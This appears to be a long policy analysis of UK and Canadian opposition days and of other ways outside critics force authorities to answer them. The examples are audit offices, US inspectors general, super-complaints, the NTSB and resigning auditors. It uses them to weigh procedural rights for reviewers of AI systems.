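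In *Governing by Time Allocation*, Pelletier describes how Pierre Trudeau's government in Canada forced through a rule in July 1969 that lets ministers limit debate on a bill without any other party's agreement. Every opposition party objected, but the government used closure, a motion that ends debate, and won by 142 votes to 84. By August 2021 the House had limited debate 302 times under the rule. Trudeau had asked whether a government that introduced supply days could be trying to muzzle the opposition. An authority that gave AI reviewers a few reserved days might likewise cite those days as a reason to refuse them a hearing at other times.

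Ministers probably preserve opposition days mainly because they expect to need them after losing an election. The Institute for Government points out that many of the opposition's rights rest on convention, and that a party that constantly obstructed business might provoke the government into curtailing them. AI reviewers will never take office, so ministers would not have the same reason to protect the reviewers' days.

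In Britain, it depends largely on goodwill when opposition days are held, whether a long session gets extra ones and whether ministers avoid making statements on those days. In 2009 a select committee proposed a business committee to draw up the Commons' agenda. Most legislatures have such a committee in some form. The coalition government that took office in 2010 promised a vote on the idea, but Evans reports that it quietly disappeared.

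Canada's link between opposition days and supply seems the most useful protection for reviewers to copy, because it doesn't depend on anyone expecting to change places. Parliament could refuse to vote on the AI regulator's budget until that year's reserved sessions had taken place. Without some deadline, a minister who disliked the sessions could keep postponing them.

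## What opposition days have changed, and how governments blunt them

Since the 1982 reform, British governments have lost only one vote on an opposition day motion they opposed, in April 2009. The previous such loss was in January 1978, when the days were still supply days. Keir Starmer's government, which left office in July 2026, lost no Commons votes.

### The record in votes

At least seven other opposition motions passed in counted votes between 2017 and 2021. Nobody voted against any of them, because the government had told its MPs to abstain.

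| Date | Subject | Party | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2009 | Settlement rights for Gurkhas | Liberal Democrat | 267–246 |
| 18 October 2017 | Pausing the rollout of universal credit, the main working-age benefit | Labour | 299–0 |
| 29 November 2017 | Women affected by the rise in the state pension age | SNP | 288–0 |
| 28 March 2018 | Local government funding | Labour | 238–0 |
| 28 March 2018 | Police funding | Labour | 203–0 |
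| 18 January 2021 | Universal credit and working tax credit | Labour | 278–0 |
| 18 January 2021 | Remote education and free school meals | Labour | 272–0 |
| 15 September 2021 | Cancelling a cut to universal credit | Labour | 253–0 |

Other motions passed in those years without a count, since MPs only vote individually if some of them shout "no".

When the government does take part, the opposition usually loses, sometimes narrowly. According to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2009), MPs rejected a motion on a third runway at Heathrow by 297 votes to 278 in January 2009, and one on the extradition treaty with the United States by 291 to 236 that July. Few people remember either debate, though both came within three months of the Gurkha vote.

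Government defeats of any kind are rare. In a Commons exchange that Parallel Parliament reproduces, one MP put the number at 120 between 1918 and 2015, most of them on legislation.

### The Gurkhas

Gurkhas are Nepalese soldiers who serve in the British army. On 24 April 2009 the Labour government published guidelines that would have let only some Gurkha veterans settle in the UK. Five days later the Liberal Democrats used an opposition day to demand an equal right of residence for all of them. The Conservatives and 27 Labour MPs supported the motion, according to RNZ's *UK govt defeated over Gurkha rules* (2009), and it passed by 21 votes.

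Ministers had begun to give way before the vote. A Labour rebel wrote in Progressive Britain's *The Gurkhas last battle* (2009) that the Home Secretary emailed MPs during the debate to announce a change in the planned review of the policy. The same MP had earlier passed on a committee's plea for all former Gurkhas to have settlement rights. The reply took six months and arrived on the day the guidelines came out, whereas the opposition day got a minister to make an emergency statement within hours.

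That statement conceded less than the motion asked for. Phil Woolas, the immigration minister, promised decisions on outstanding applications by the end of May and new proposals before the summer recess. But the applications would be decided under the existing rules, and Woolas said ministers could not responsibly rush into a new policy, as the Oldham Chronicle's *Gurkha victory as MPs do about-turn* reported. The following week the Home Affairs Committee questioned Woolas and a defence minister about how they would carry out the will of the House. It had arranged the session before the defeat, according to UK Parliament's *Evidence session on Gurkhas settlement rights* (2009). On 21 May the government gave way and let any Gurkha veteran with at least four years' service settle.

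Ministers faced other pressures besides the vote. A High Court judge had ruled the earlier policy unlawful in September 2008, and the actor Joanna Lumley was leading a very popular campaign. The government would probably have had to change its position eventually. The opposition day seems to have brought the decision forward and made it more generous, but nobody can say by how much.

### Fracking

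On 19 October 2022 Labour proposed a motion to set aside a later day for a bill to ban fracking. Liz Truss's government could have let an ordinary opposition motion pass and then ignored it, but this one would have required the Commons to spend time on Labour's bill, and MPs might have passed it.

Many Conservative MPs disliked fracking, so their party managers told them to treat the vote as a test of confidence in the government. At the end of the debate the minister, Graham Stuart, said it was not. Some Conservatives no longer knew what would happen to them if they rebelled, and angry scenes broke out as MPs went to vote. Labour lost by 326 votes to 230. Truss announced her resignation the next day, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on fracking within a week.

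Stuart was still annoyed about it nearly four years later. In Westminster Brief's *Points of Order* (2026), he tells the Commons that the instruction to contradict the party managers came from the prime minister's office. The Speaker then orders him to sit down.

Labour therefore lost the vote but got much of what it wanted, though its motion was only a small part of the reason. Truss's tax plans had caused turmoil in the financial markets, and the Home Secretary had resigned on the day of the vote. The motion did force Conservatives to choose in public between backing their leader and opposing a policy that many of their constituents hated, which a reviewer's session without a vote could not do.

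### Gaza

On 21 February 2024 the SNP used one of its three opposition days to call for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. The debate was awkward for Labour because several of its frontbenchers had resigned the previous November to support an earlier SNP motion on the subject. Labour planned to abstain on the SNP's text and vote for its own amendment, which called for an "immediate humanitarian ceasefire". According to PoliticsHome, Labour's version criticised Hamas and left out the SNP's reference to the collective punishment of Palestinians. The Conservative government's version called for a humanitarian pause.

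Under precedent, the Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, would have selected only the government's amendment, but he also selected Labour's so that MPs could consider the widest possible range of options. Evans (2024), in *What was the problem with House of Commons Standing Orders*, explains that this hurt the SNP because MPs would decide on Labour's amendment before voting on the SNP's own words, which would disappear if the amendment passed. The government then withdrew from the proceedings, and Labour's amendment passed without a count. The only count that evening was on whether to sit in private, which MPs rejected by 212 to 20. The SNP never got a vote on its motion, and Hoyle apologised.

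Evans thinks a vote on Labour's amendment between the other two votes might have satisfied everyone. The obstacle was the word "forthwith" in the standing order, which requires the vote on the government's amendment to follow immediately. In January 2019 an earlier Speaker, John Bercow, had decided that "forthwith" ruled out further debate but still allowed an amendment. Hoyle could have used that reading, though many MPs had criticised it. Rewriting the order would solve the problem for the SNP, but on every opposition day the Speaker would then have to decide which of the smaller parties' amendments deserved a vote.

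As Evans points out, the SNP's motion made no demand of the government. It changed the position of Labour, which had not previously called for an immediate ceasefire, so the day had some effect even though the SNP lost control of it. The day also shows that a small group can lose its slot to a larger ally as well as to the government. A small research group with a reserved session on AI would need a rule preventing a bigger institute from replacing its question.

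### Amending the motion

Governments usually blunt an opposition day by rewriting the motion, using the procedure described in the last section. On 11 November 2026 the Commons carried a government amendment to an opposition motion on welfare by 268 votes to 93, according to the vote-tracking site Ayes and Noes. Labour MPs cast nearly all the votes in favour and Conservative MPs nearly all those against, while 286 MPs did not vote.

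The drawback for ministers is still that their MPs vote in public against the opposition's own words. Derek Thomas, a former Conservative MP, complains that oppositions word their motions cleverly so that government MPs cannot support them, and that campaign leaflets then accuse those MPs of voting to dump sewage in the sea. Some motions surely are written for the leaflets, but a government with a better policy on sewage can put it in an amendment and defend it.

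### Abstaining

Theresa May's government avoided both the vote and the leaflets in 2017. It had lost its majority in the June election, and on 13 September Labour used the first opposition day of the new parliament to debate NHS pay and university tuition fees. The Democratic Unionist Party, whose votes kept May in office, had similar policies in its manifesto, so the government could expect to lose. May ordered Conservative MPs to abstain, and both motions passed without a recorded vote. *Leadsom defends Tory abstentions in pay cap vote* (Rutter, 2017) quotes Andrea Leadsom, the Leader of the House, as saying that the policy had already been "thoroughly covered".

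A Conservative MP gave a franker defence in October, in a debate reproduced in Streetguide's *Government Policy on the Proceedings of the House* (2017). The MP said that if the party had voted against a motion calling for fair pay, Labour would have put out leaflets saying that Conservatives opposed a pay rise. The MP called this a trap and admitted that the Conservatives would have set the same one in opposition. Alistair Carmichael, the Liberal Democrat who had secured the debate, objected that he had not stood for Parliament to join a debating society.

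Governments can abstain on opposition motions, which weakens the argument that reserved time forces a leadership to vote a popular bill down in public. Most opposition motions only express an opinion, so a government can let them pass and carry on as before.

Labour responded by making abstention harder. Some of its MPs shouted against their own motion to force a count and then voted for it, which produced the 299–0 result on universal credit. Bercow told ministers that they could not abstain and then say they hadn't lost. From November 2017 Labour also used its opposition days to demand government papers, and ministers could not treat those demands as mere opinion.

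The government finally voted against one of these demands on 2 May 2018, in a debate on the Windrush scandal, in which long-settled Caribbean migrants had been treated as illegal immigrants. Labour lost by 316 votes to 221. Defty (2018), in *Why Labour’s defeat on the Windrush motion was a victory for Parliament*, argues that Labour had gone too far by using the same tactic for the fifth time in six months and asking for eight years of emails and text messages. Only 180 of Labour's 258 MPs turned up to support the motion, probably in part because local elections were the next day. Defty still counts the debate as a gain, because the new Home Secretary had to defend the government and the immigration minister promised to update a committee regularly on detentions and deportations.

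Boris Johnson's government at first voted on opposition motions in the normal way. In October 2020 its MPs defeated Labour's motion on school meals by 322 to 261, and many of them received online abuse and threats. Because of the public anger, the government went back to abstaining.

The days on which the government abstained are probably a better guide for AI reviewers than the Gurkha vote. Reviewers would get roughly what Labour still had when the government abstained in September 2017, which was a debate with a minister present.

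### Ignoring the result, and the 12-week promise

In January 2019 a Commons committee reviewed the abstentions and the demands for papers. It concluded that ministers should take House resolutions seriously but that these may have no legal effect, according to UK Parliament's *Government should respect Commons resolutions, but they do not change the law* (2019). A government that ignores a resolution therefore risks only embarrassment.

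Bercow's complaints led to a concession. On 26 October, Leadsom (2017) promised that whenever the House approved an opposition motion, the relevant minister would make a statement within 12 weeks, including any action taken. PoliticsHome's *Fury as government offers three month window to respond* reported that Valerie Vaz, Labour's spokesperson on Commons business, attacked the plan, and that another senior Labour MP accused ministers of contempt for Parliament. In answer to a follow-up question, Leadsom said ministers would come to the chamber where possible but might sometimes reply in writing (Parallel Parliament, *Opposition Days*, 2017).

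It is hard to say whether ministers kept the promise, because nobody seems to have published a count of how many replies arrived, how many were late, or how many did more than restate the government's policy. The promise covered only motions that the House had approved, so a government could escape the duty by voting a motion down. Within a week, Vaz was asking whether "in due course", a minister's answer about the release of Brexit papers, meant the same 12 weeks. Leadsom replied later in the exchange (Parallel Parliament, *Business of the House*, 2017).

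To avoid these faults, a duty to reply to AI reviewers should apply whether or not anyone votes. The legislature should also publish a list of overdue replies, so that missed deadlines are at least visible.

### Choosing the date

The government can also deny the opposition its days by not scheduling them. There was no opposition day between 25 January and 13 September 2017, although an election took up part of that time. By Carmichael's count, the opposition waited 27 sitting days after the election for its first one, compared with 13 in 2015, 16 in 2010 and 12 in 2005. Evans and the Institute for Government both report that the government allocated none from November 2018 to April 2019, during the worst of the arguments over Brexit.

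A government supporter replied in 2017 that governments of every party had provided the required number of days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Policy on the Proceedings of the House Debate* (2017). That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about going five months without an opposition day, which matters a great deal if the main decisions are made in that time.

A dispute arose in July 2026 when the government, with one day's notice, replaced a planned opposition debate with one on Iran. The opposition had wanted to use its time on 15 July to argue that the Commons should be able to question the new prime minister on Monday 20 July, the day he was due to take office, shortly before the summer recess. Otherwise, one MP said, the Commons would not hear from him for more than 50 days.

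Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, said that the government had not known the wording of the opposition's motions and had not wanted to "hang around". An opposition MP replied that party managers had already told the government the subject. In Westminster Brief's transcript, the Speaker confirms that the opposition still had until the end of that day to table its motions. Iran may have been the more urgent subject, but the short notice that normally helps an opposition surprise ministers had given them a reason to cancel.

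An AI reviewer would be more vulnerable than an opposition party to losing its slot, because a government can always find something more urgent than a technical report. Fixed dates would help, along with an automatic replacement date within a week or two if an emergency takes the slot.

### Whether the days are theatre

Peter Gibson, another former Conservative MP, argues against opposition days: "In practical terms, these votes change nothing". He says they are votes on a statement, which cannot alter the law or government policy.

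He is mostly right about the law, with one exception. Ministers make many detailed rules through regulations, which the Commons can reject within a time limit. The tuition fee regulations that Labour attacked in September 2017 had come before the House the previous December and taken effect on 20 February. In the October debate, the Conservative MP who defended abstention pointed out that there had been three opposition days between those dates, all in January, and that a vote on any of them could have stopped the regulations. Labour used those days for other subjects, and by September it was too late to reject the regulations.

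Policy is another matter, because it has often changed around the time of an opposition day, including after motions that failed:

- On the day of the October 2017 debate on universal credit, the government announced that calls to the benefit's helpline would be free. The next month it shortened the wait for a first payment from six weeks to five, but it did not pause the rollout as the motion had demanded.
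- Less than three weeks after defeating the motion on school meals in October 2020, the government announced a £170 million winter grant for struggling families. The footballer Marcus Rashford had led a national campaign on the issue for months.
- In January 2021 the Commons called for the government to keep a £20-a-week increase in universal credit. The prime minister was already reported to be reconsidering the cut, according to tutor2u (2021), and in March the government extended the increase for six months.
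- In September 2021 the Commons made the same demand again, by 253 votes to 0, and the government cut the benefit anyway.

The last two cases make it hard to give the votes much credit. The party, the subject and the government were the same, and both motions passed without opposition. The outcomes probably differed because the country was in lockdown in January, while the economy had reopened by September. Vaz told the Commons that ministers had adopted Labour's policies on pay and tuition fees within weeks of the September 2017 debates, but the government had been under pressure on both since the election.

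### What the research measures

Political scientists have tried to separate the opposition's influence on government from other influences. In *Who Sets the Agenda and Who Responds to It in the Danish Parliament?*, Green-Pedersen and Mortensen (2010) tracked how much attention Danish parties gave to different issues. They distinguished each party's own agenda from the party system's agenda, which consists of the issues all parties feel obliged to address. Opposition parties could keep returning to the issues that suited them, while governing parties had to respond to whatever was on the party system's agenda, partly because voters hold a government responsible for every problem.

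This is better evidence than a few famous debates, because it includes issues on which the opposition got nowhere. But it measures attention, and ministers can discuss a problem for years without solving it. Seeberg (2013) also studied Denmark and argued in *The Opposition's Policy Influence through Issue Politicisation* that sustained criticism from the opposition can change policy as well as the subject of debate. Danish governments usually lack a majority, so they have more reason to listen to the opposition than most British governments do.

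*How Much Power Do Oppositions Have?* (Garritzmann 2017) compares the rules of 21 democracies and scores the opportunities that parliaments give oppositions to control the government and to present alternatives to it. The scores do not measure whether governments change course as a result, and ministers in a country with many reserved days could still ignore them.

The most useful study of Britain, *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016), traced more than 4,000 amendments to 12 government bills and drew on interviews with about 120 people involved. Almost all the amendments that passed were the government's own, but many of them responded to points that other MPs and peers had raised earlier. Ministers also adjusted bills in advance to avoid trouble. If opposition days work in the same way, counting votes will understate their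 effect. The helpline announcement and the Home Secretary's email during the Gurkha debate both look like concessions of this kind.

But remembered concessions are a biased sample. The Gurkha debate is famous because the government lost and then changed its policy, while hundreds of other debates have been forgotten. A fair test would start from the House of Commons Library's complete list, updated in July 2026, which gives the date, party and outcome of every opposition day debate since 1992. Researchers could draw a random sample, check whether policy moved towards the motion over the following year, and compare the results with similar issues that got no debate, though nobody appears to have done this.

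Even that test would miss some of the effect. Ministers who know a debate may come could quietly fix a problem so that the opposition chooses another subject, and the fix would never appear on the list. The test would also provide little evidence about critics without a party behind them, since ministers who gave way to Labour or the Liberal Democrats were often thinking about the next election.

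## Unelected bodies that can already force a hearing or a reply

An opposition party can make ministers listen partly because it might replace them. Auditors, inspectors, accident investigators and consumer groups have no prospect of taking office, but the law gives some of them ways to put a criticism in front of an authority that would rather ignore it. Few of them get everything an opposition party gets. A US inspector general can have a warning delivered to Congress but cannot make Congress discuss it, and a British consumer group can demand a written answer from a regulator but has no debating chamber in which to dispute it.

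### Auditors with a committee waiting for them

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) checks whether government departments spend money well. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons and serves a single ten-year term. The National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller "complete discretion" over what to examine and a right to departments' documents. MPs can suggest subjects but can't insist on them. The Act also forbids the NAO to question the merits of a policy's objectives. The NAO could report, for example, that the government ran an AI testing programme badly, but not that the programme had the wrong aims.

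The NAO publishes several dozen major reports a year. Many of them lead to a hearing and a reply, in these steps:

1. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs with an opposition chair, takes up a report and questions the senior civil servant responsible in public.
2. The committee publishes its own report, with recommendations.
3. The government replies, normally within two months, and states which recommendations it accepts and when it expects to carry them out.
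4. The Treasury publishes later updates on the recommendations that the government accepted.

Governments usually accept about nine in ten of the committee's recommendations. That rate probably overstates the committee's influence, since a department can accept advice to do what it already planned to do. The updates are still a useful check, because the committee can call a department back if it has not acted.

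The Act does not require the committee to take up any particular report, but the committee takes up many because examining the NAO's work is its main job. The committee is not always quick to do so. The NAO reported on the use of AI in government in March 2024, and the committee published its own report a year later, after a general election had interrupted its work.

The Pergau dam affair shows how an audit report can help campaigners challenge a government decision. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the civil servant in charge of British overseas aid, advised against spending £234 million on a hydroelectric dam in Malaysia. Ministers told him to pay. The NAO reported on the project in October 1993, and the committee questioned Lankester in public the following January. A campaign group then took the government to court, and in November 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. Neither the NAO nor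 the committee could have stopped the payments, but they put Lankester's objections on the public record, where the campaigners could use them.

Under the standing orders of Canada's House of Commons, every report from the Auditor General goes automatically to the public accounts committee as soon as the Speaker presents it to the House. The committee can ask for a full government response to its own reports, which is due within 120 days. But the committee decides which of the Auditor General's reports deserve a hearing, and although its chair comes from the official opposition, most of its members belong to the governing party in a majority parliament.

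The best-known Canadian audit report had its effect largely without the committee. In February 2004 the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, reported that a federal sponsorship programme in Quebec had paid large fees to advertising firms for little or no work. The prime minister, Paul Martin, announced a public inquiry the same day. The committee also held hearings, but an election soon cut them short, and the Liberals lost their majority. But few findings about AI models will be as easy for voters to understand as a scandal about money paid to a party's friends.

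Both auditors have a legal right to the evidence, which AI reviewers lack, and both examine bodies that parliament itself funds.

### The seven-day letter

In the United States, most large federal agencies have an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of these posts. The president nominates 35 of the inspectors, subject to Senate approval, and the heads of the bodies they oversee appoint the other 35. All but two must immediately tell the agency head about "particularly serious or flagrant" problems in how the agency runs its programmes. The head must then send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven calendar days.

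Seven days is fast for a government, and the ban on changes stops an agency head from softening the text. But Congress does not have to act on the letter or even hold a hearing about it.

Inspectors general hardly ever send a seven-day letter. Federal News Network reported in 2012, citing Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that no inspector sent one between 1990 and the middle of 1998, and only one did in the three years from the start of fiscal year 2008. Darrell Issa, the Republican who then chaired the House oversight committee, complained that inspectors were using the threat of a letter to make agencies act, which left Congress uninformed. His complaint followed an investigation into the General Services Administration, which had spent about $800,000 on a conference in Las Vegas. Congress learned of the investigation only when it was almost a year old and the press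 had found out.

The threat of a seven-day letter may work even when none is sent, because an inspector general has no reason to send the letter if the agency gives way on seeing a draft. A count of zero could equally mean that inspectors general are timid, or that they have easier ways to reach Congress. The last explanation fits the Department of Transportation, where the inspector general told Issa that the office had sent no seven-day letters since January 2009. Over the same period, according to DOT OIG (2012), the office gave testimony or written statements to 31 congressional hearings, regularly briefed committee staff, and sent them a monthly list of its work.

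In 2019, during a dispute with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, the agency's acting inspector general, Charles Sheehan, threatened to send the letter and then sent it. One of Sheehan's audits examined whether Jackson had interfered with a scientist's testimony to Congress, and Jackson would not tell the auditors who had given him an advance copy of the testimony. Jackson had also refused an interview in a separate investigation.

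On 24 October Sheehan sent the head of the agency a draft letter and gave Jackson four days to cooperate. Neither official who received the draft had replied by 29 October, according to a timeline from EPA OIG (2019), the inspector general's office. Sheehan then issued the final letter, in which EPA OIG (2019) reported Jackson's two refusals as a "particularly serious or flagrant problem". On 13 December the chairs of three House committees wrote to the head of the EPA about the matter, according to House Oversight Democrats (2019). Jackson sat for the interview five days later.

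Bogardus (2020), in *Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down*, reports that Jackson had resumed talks with the inspector's office after the letter went out and spent a month negotiating conditions. The chairs' intervention therefore doesn't fully explain the outcome, though it may have helped to end the negotiations. Jackson said he "just wanted it to be over with". He never told the auditors where the testimony came from, and the EPA stood by legal advice that the inspector general could not compel staff to give interviews. Sheehan had got half of what he asked for about seven weeks after sending the letter.

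The routine reporting duties of inspectors general, which the Congressional Research Service describes, may matter more. Most inspectors general must report every six months and list the recommendations that their agency has not carried out. The agency head has 30 days to send each report to Congress and can add comments but not change the text. Inspectors for most executive agencies also write an annual statement of the agency's most serious management problems, which the agency must print unaltered in its financial report. Many inspectors' budget requests have a similar protection, because Congress sees the original request as well as the president's proposal.

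Like reserved time, these duties recur on fixed dates and don't depend on a crisis. But they don't protect the inspector's job. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors.

### The right to an answer in 90 days

Section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* lets British consumer groups make a super-complaint to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), alleging that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days, stating what action it will take, if any, and giving its reasons even if it decides to do nothing.

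Only bodies that a minister has designated can use the right, and the minister can also lengthen or shorten the 90 days by order, unless either House of Parliament objects. This control is a fairly small worry for consumer groups, since they mostly complain about companies. It would be more serious for AI reviewers, who might want to complain about the government that decides whether they qualify.

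Consumer groups have made roughly one super-complaint a year at most. *How Super-Complaints Have Shaped UK Legislation and Regulation* (Rankin, 2024) credits super-complaints with exposing the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, surcharges for paying by card, and higher prices for loyal customers. The insurance case began with a complaint by the charity Citizens Advice in 2005, and the 90-day reply started a process that took well over a decade. Banks eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation, but only after long investigations by several regulators and a court case that the banks lost in 2011.

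On 23 September 2025 the consumer group Which? complained about home and travel insurance to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has a similar duty to respond. Which? alleged that insurers treated customers badly when they made claims, and that the FCA had failed in its duty to protect them. It asked for a market study, an in-depth investigation of the whole market.

The FCA replied on 18 December, four days before its 90-day deadline. Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown* describes a 38-page document in which the FCA rejected the charge that it had done too little but accepted that the market had clear weaknesses. Some of the FCA's own figures supported Which?'s complaint. In 2024 insurers accepted 63 per cent of claims on buildings insurance, compared with 99 per cent on motor insurance. The FCA pointed out that its figures count reported losses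 that the policy never covered as refused claims, so some of the gap comes from customers misunderstanding what they had bought.

The FCA's *Response to Which?’s super-complaint on addressing poor consumer outcomes* (2025) also helps separate what the complaint changed from what would have happened anyway. It lists ten continuing or planned actions and labels five of them new, one expanded and four ongoing. Some of the new ones are modest, such as considering how to record the outcomes of claims, and the list doesn't include a market study of home and travel insurance. Still, most of the actions have starting dates, and the FCA says how it expects to judge success, such as by fewer complaints and higher acceptance rates, so Which? can check for these in a year or two.

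In 2017 ministers promised to respond to opposition motions within 12 weeks, almost the same deadline as for a super-complaint. But a super-complaint needs no vote, and the reply has to give reasons.

### Super-complaints about online safety

Since the start of 2026, organisations have also been able to make super-complaints about online services to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. They can raise risks of significant harm to users or the public, or significant threats to free expression. This version is closer to what AI reviewers would need, because the complaints concern the safety of technology and the organisations making them must be experts.

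No minister draws up a list of organisations. Instead, the *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* set criteria, and Ofcom applies them to each organisation that complains. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) summarises them. An organisation must:

- represent users, the public or a particular group of people
- be reliably independent of the services that Ofcom regulates
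- routinely make a significant expert contribution to public discussion of online safety
- be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance on complaints.

Ofcom takes up to 30 days to check eligibility and then usually replies within another 90, so an organisation could wait about four months, or longer if Ofcom pauses the 90 days while it waits for further information. An organisation that has qualified before can ask for a 15-day eligibility check if it complains again within five years.

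Under Ofcom's *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), an organisation can pass the independence test even if it receives funding from a regulated company or does joint research with one. It must show that its governance keeps it independent, and Ofcom encourages it to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Reset Tech, which Ofcom consulted, had warned that a strict test would exclude credible organisations that had worked with platforms. A strict test for AI reviewers would exclude many of them for the same reason.

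The expertise test drew objections from both sides. Meta said it could not tell how Ofcom would decide whether someone had "contributed significantly" as an expert. Which? worried about groups that spot a new danger before they have published anything on online safety, such as a charity for older people that notices its members losing money to a scam. Ofcom answered that organisations must meet every criterion, but said it could still look into an ineligible group's complaint outside the formal process. A group whose complaint is handled that way has no right to a reply.

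The complaint must also identify its sources and include enough information for Ofcom to check and interpret them. This is a sensible protection against scares, but a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement might be unable to comply.

Ofcom had received no super-complaints as of 16 July 2026, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). This may not mean much yet, because Ofcom published its final guidance only in February and a well-evidenced complaint takes months to prepare. It does suggest that fears of an overwhelming number of complaints were exaggerated.

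### Accident investigators who cannot make rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It can't issue regulations or fines, so it relies on recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation and railway regulators, to respond in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the NTSB sends the Secretary. The response, which is public, must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for anything it adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses.

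The NTSB then grades the response to each recommendation, marking it, for example, as open with an acceptable response or closed with an unacceptable one. A department can't end the matter just by replying, because the NTSB decides whether the action was good enough and keeps the case in its public database.

The board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and it says that recipients have acted acceptably on over 80 per cent. That is a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone to act. Most of the recommendations never come up at a congressional hearing, and the 90-day duty covers only the Secretary, so it can't explain why airlines and manufacturers comply. Acceptance is probably easier because an accident has already happened, nobody seriously doubts the board's technical competence, and many of the recommendations ask for something small and specific, such as inspecting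 a part or changing a manual.

Expensive recommendations can take decades to carry out, even when the NTSB receives many replies about them. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, killing four people, the board began to call for systems that would automatically stop a train before a crash. The technology was on its list of most-wanted improvements from 1990. Railways objected to the cost, and regulators did not require the systems. Congress required them in October 2008, a month after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

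An AI reviewer would often ask for precautions before any accident has happened, and would ask a company to delay a product it badly wants to sell. The railway case may therefore be a better guide than the overall acceptance rate.

### The auditor who resigns

The closest private-sector parallel is in British company law. Under section 518 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor who resigns can require the company's directors to call a general meeting of shareholders to hear why. The right applies only if the auditor leaves a written statement of reasons or other matters that shareholders or creditors ought to know. The auditor can also ask the company to circulate a statement before the meeting, and has a right to attend and speak.

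The directors have 21 days to call the meeting, and it must take place within 28 days of the notice. If an auditor resigned on 1 March, the shareholders would meet by 19 April. Directors who fail to call the meeting commit an offence. The directors can ask a court to block the circulated statement, but only on the ground that the auditor is abusing the right in order to get needless publicity for defamatory material.

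This is a stronger right to force a hearing than any that inspectors general or consumer groups have, because the audience has to assemble. But the auditor has to give up the client to use it, which is a serious loss. Auditors seem to use it very rarely, though nobody appears to publish a count. Most prefer to leave quietly with a short statement, and other clients might hesitate to hire a firm known for calling meetings.

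The effect of the meeting also depends on who the shareholders are. At a large listed company, the auditor can tell investors who may know nothing about the problem and who can vote the directors out. At a company whose founders hold most of the votes, the auditor would be explaining the problem to the people who caused it. An embedded assessor who left an AI developer would also face shareholders who might profit from the risk that worried the assessor, while most of the people in danger would own no shares.

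### Two rights held by citizens

Any British citizen or UK resident can start a petition on Parliament's website if five others support it. At 10,000 signatures the government gives a written response. At 100,000 the Petitions Committee, a group of backbench MPs, considers the petition for debate. It nearly always arranges one, usually in Westminster Hall on a Monday afternoon, but it can decline if MPs have debated the subject recently or are about to.

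The largest petition so far, to cancel Brexit, drew more than 6.1 million signatures in early 2019, and MPs debated it on 1 April. The government had already replied that it would not cancel Brexit, and it kept to that position. Popular support gets the subject onto the agenda, but the debate ends without a vote on the petition's demand, and the petitioners have no further part in the procedure.

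The German-speaking region of eastern Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, gives far fewer citizens a much stronger right. In 2019 its parliament set up a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 members. The council chooses a subject and convenes a citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, to study it and write recommendations. Anyone can propose a subject with the support of 100 residents. Past subjects include nursing care and housing.

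A parliamentary committee must discuss the recommendations in public with members of the citizens' assembly. The committee and the responsible minister must then say whether and how they will carry out each one, and justify any refusal. About a year later, the politicians and the citizens meet again to review what has happened.

The region has held roughly one assembly a year. The parliament has taken up parts of the assemblies' recommendations, but it is hard to tell how many of those measures it would have adopted anyway. The politicians created the system, so they have an interest in making it look successful. Such a system would also be harder to make work in a national parliament arguing with an AI company than in a small parliament that wants to listen.

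The British petition system requires a thousand times as many signatures as the Belgian one and gives petitioners much less in return. The Belgian citizens have someone whose job is to ask later what the minister did, while British petitioners have to start again or find an MP who is willing to keep asking.

### Deadline, reply or committee

The rights differ most in what happens after the critic has spoken.

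| Right | Deadline | Public reply with reasons | Who can press the matter further |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK audit report | Normally two months, after the committee reports | Yes | Public Accounts Committee |
| Canadian audit report | 120 days, if the committee asks for a response | Yes, if the committee asks | Public accounts committee |
| Seven-day letter | Seven days to forward it | Not required | Any congressional committee that wants to |
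| Super-complaint | 90 days | Yes | Nobody in particular |
| NTSB recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Yes | The NTSB, and sometimes Congress |
| Resigning auditor | About seven weeks to the meeting | Not required | Shareholders |
| UK petition | None in law | A written response and a minister's speech | Any MP who wants to |
| East Belgian assembly | Follow-up after about a year | Yes | Parliamentary committee, with the citizens present |

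Deadlines affect the timing of an authority's reply much more than its content. The seven-day letter has the shortest deadline in the table, but inspectors rarely send it, and when Sheehan did, the agency met the legal requirements and went on arguing. Deadlines do keep authorities from evading a question by delaying their reply. The FCA used 86 of its 90 days and might well have taken longer without a limit.

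A public reply with reasons seems to do more, particularly when the authority has no strong motive to refuse. It gives the critic something specific to check, such as the FCA's list of actions or the timetables that the Secretary of Transportation must give the NTSB. The NTSB's record is the best evidence that a technical body can get results this way without a committee's support. When the authority does have a strong motive to refuse, it can simply reply with a well-written refusal, and the railways and their regulators resisted for decades.

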